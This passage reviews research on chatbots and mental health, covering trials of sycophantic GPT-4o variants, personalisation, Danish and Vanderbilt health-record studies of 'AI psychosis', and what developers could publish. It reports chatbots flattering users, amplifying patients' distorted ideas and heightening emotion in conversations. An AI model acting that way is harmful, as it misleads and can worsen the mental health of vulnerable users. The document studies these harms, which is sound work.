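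*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Participants used a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or no chatbot, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. People with the flattering version were less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with others. Emotional wellbeing did not differ between users of the three versions.

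The group without a chatbot filled in surveys at the start and end but had nothing to do in between, so any difference between the groups could come from chatbot users regularly reflecting on their problems. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a design that reduces this problem. For three weeks, some participants talked to the companion chatbot Replika and others played games.

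The effects of repeated chatbot use can easily be mistaken for the effects of a feature. In a Google DeepMind trial reported in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. The chatbot had access to information about some participants but not others. People's perceptions of the chatbot's usefulness and their feelings of closeness changed over the week, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalisation. Without the non-personalised group, a company might have attributed those changes to its new memory feature.

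### What these averages can hide

None of the trials is large enough to rule out serious harm to a small minority. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a moderate difference in averages (d = 0.30). A study with groups of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the deterioration rate from 5% to about 10%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller rise.

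Averages are even less informative. Suppose the relationship-seeking variants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had made 2% of people worse by two standard deviations and had not affected anyone else. Two standard deviations would be 12 points on the PHQ-9 if its standard deviation is 6. The average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the published confidence interval, and it might not have fallen at all if other users had benefited. Among a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people with severe harm.

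The trials also involved little exposure. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day on ChatGPT, or about two and a half hours over the month, whereas the chat logs of people with delusional spirals averaged about 20,000 messages each.

Researchers also have to protect their participants, so they remove some of the behaviour most likely to cause harm, which makes the chatbots in trials safer than those on the market. Luettgau and colleagues replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Akbulut and colleagues noticed in a pilot that the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, and changed its instructions to prevent this.

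Observational studies can follow people for longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently through less contact with other people. The study did not assign people to use a companion, and nearly two thirds of the original group did not return. The researchers corrected statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people left.

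### What health records can show

Health records include people who are too ill to join a trial. Researchers in Denmark searched the notes of psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 patients, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The region's psychiatric services had seen nearly 54,000 patients over the period. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed to help their mental health, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

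*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* covers records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Three raters judged that 28 patients had experienced "AI psychosis", which is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had mainly amplified distorted ideas the patient already had, and 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) gives the total number of mental health patients as 215,712, so the raters identified about one in 7,700.

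That figure is probably too low, because a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient mentions it or the clinician asks, and many affected people never reach a hospital. But a mention in the notes does not prove that the chatbot made the patient worse. Another 28 patients at Vanderbilt had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to a chatbot. People with psychosis have long had delusions about the technology of their time, so some of these patients might have had similar delusions about television in another decade.

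Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the study links this timing to the model's tendency to flatter users. That is plausible, but more people were also using ChatGPT by then, and clinicians who had read about AI psychosis were more likely to ask about it.

To estimate an effect, researchers would need to compare chatbot use among patients who got worse with use among similar patients who did not. They could also compare each patient's use in the month before an episode with their use in earlier months. This would control for lasting differences between people, such as a family history of psychosis, but heavier use just before an episode could still be an early symptom.

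### What developers would have to collect and publish

Outsiders cannot run the comparison of model versions themselves, because only the company knows who used which version and when. A developer that wanted others to be able to check its claims would need to collect and publish at least the following:

- **Assignment.** The dates of each release, the versions compared and how the company decided who received them, preferably at random.
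- **Scores before and after.** A questionnaire score from a random sample of users before they get the new version, and another at a fixed date afterwards.
- **Replies.** The number of people invited and the number who answered in each group, including what their first scores were if they later stopped replying.
- **Individual change.** The share of users who got worse by more than a stated threshold, by version and starting score, as well as the averages.
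- **Serious events.** Counts of psychiatric admissions, self-harm and other severe outcomes among users who have agreed to link their health records.
- **A plan made in advance.** The outcomes, the sample size and the increase in harm that would lead the company to withdraw the version.

The plan matters because a company that examines twenty outcomes can usually find one that makes its product look safe. Outsiders also need the number of people in each group, not just percentages, to judge how large a harm the study could have missed.

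Most of this is feasible. The companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, for the trial with MIT, OpenAI registered its research questions in advance and obtained participants' explicit consent to analyse their individual data. The trial was far too small to compare deterioration rates, but the same procedures could apply to users who agree to take part when a new version comes out. Those users may differ from others, but randomly assigning them would still make the comparison fair.

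Arnaout and colleagues reviewed 135 papers on language technology and mental health and found that half relied only on technical measures of performance. They want developers of tools meant to change people's mental health to test for adverse effects and to keep looking for new risks after release. The same reasoning applies to a general-purpose chatbot, even though its maker does not intend it to change anyone's mental health.

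Publishing conversations alongside health outcomes would expose users, so some of the data could not be public. Morrin recommends collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately from transcripts and giving approved researchers access in secure environments. A company could publish totals for each chatbot version and let independent researchers check them against individual records in such an environment.
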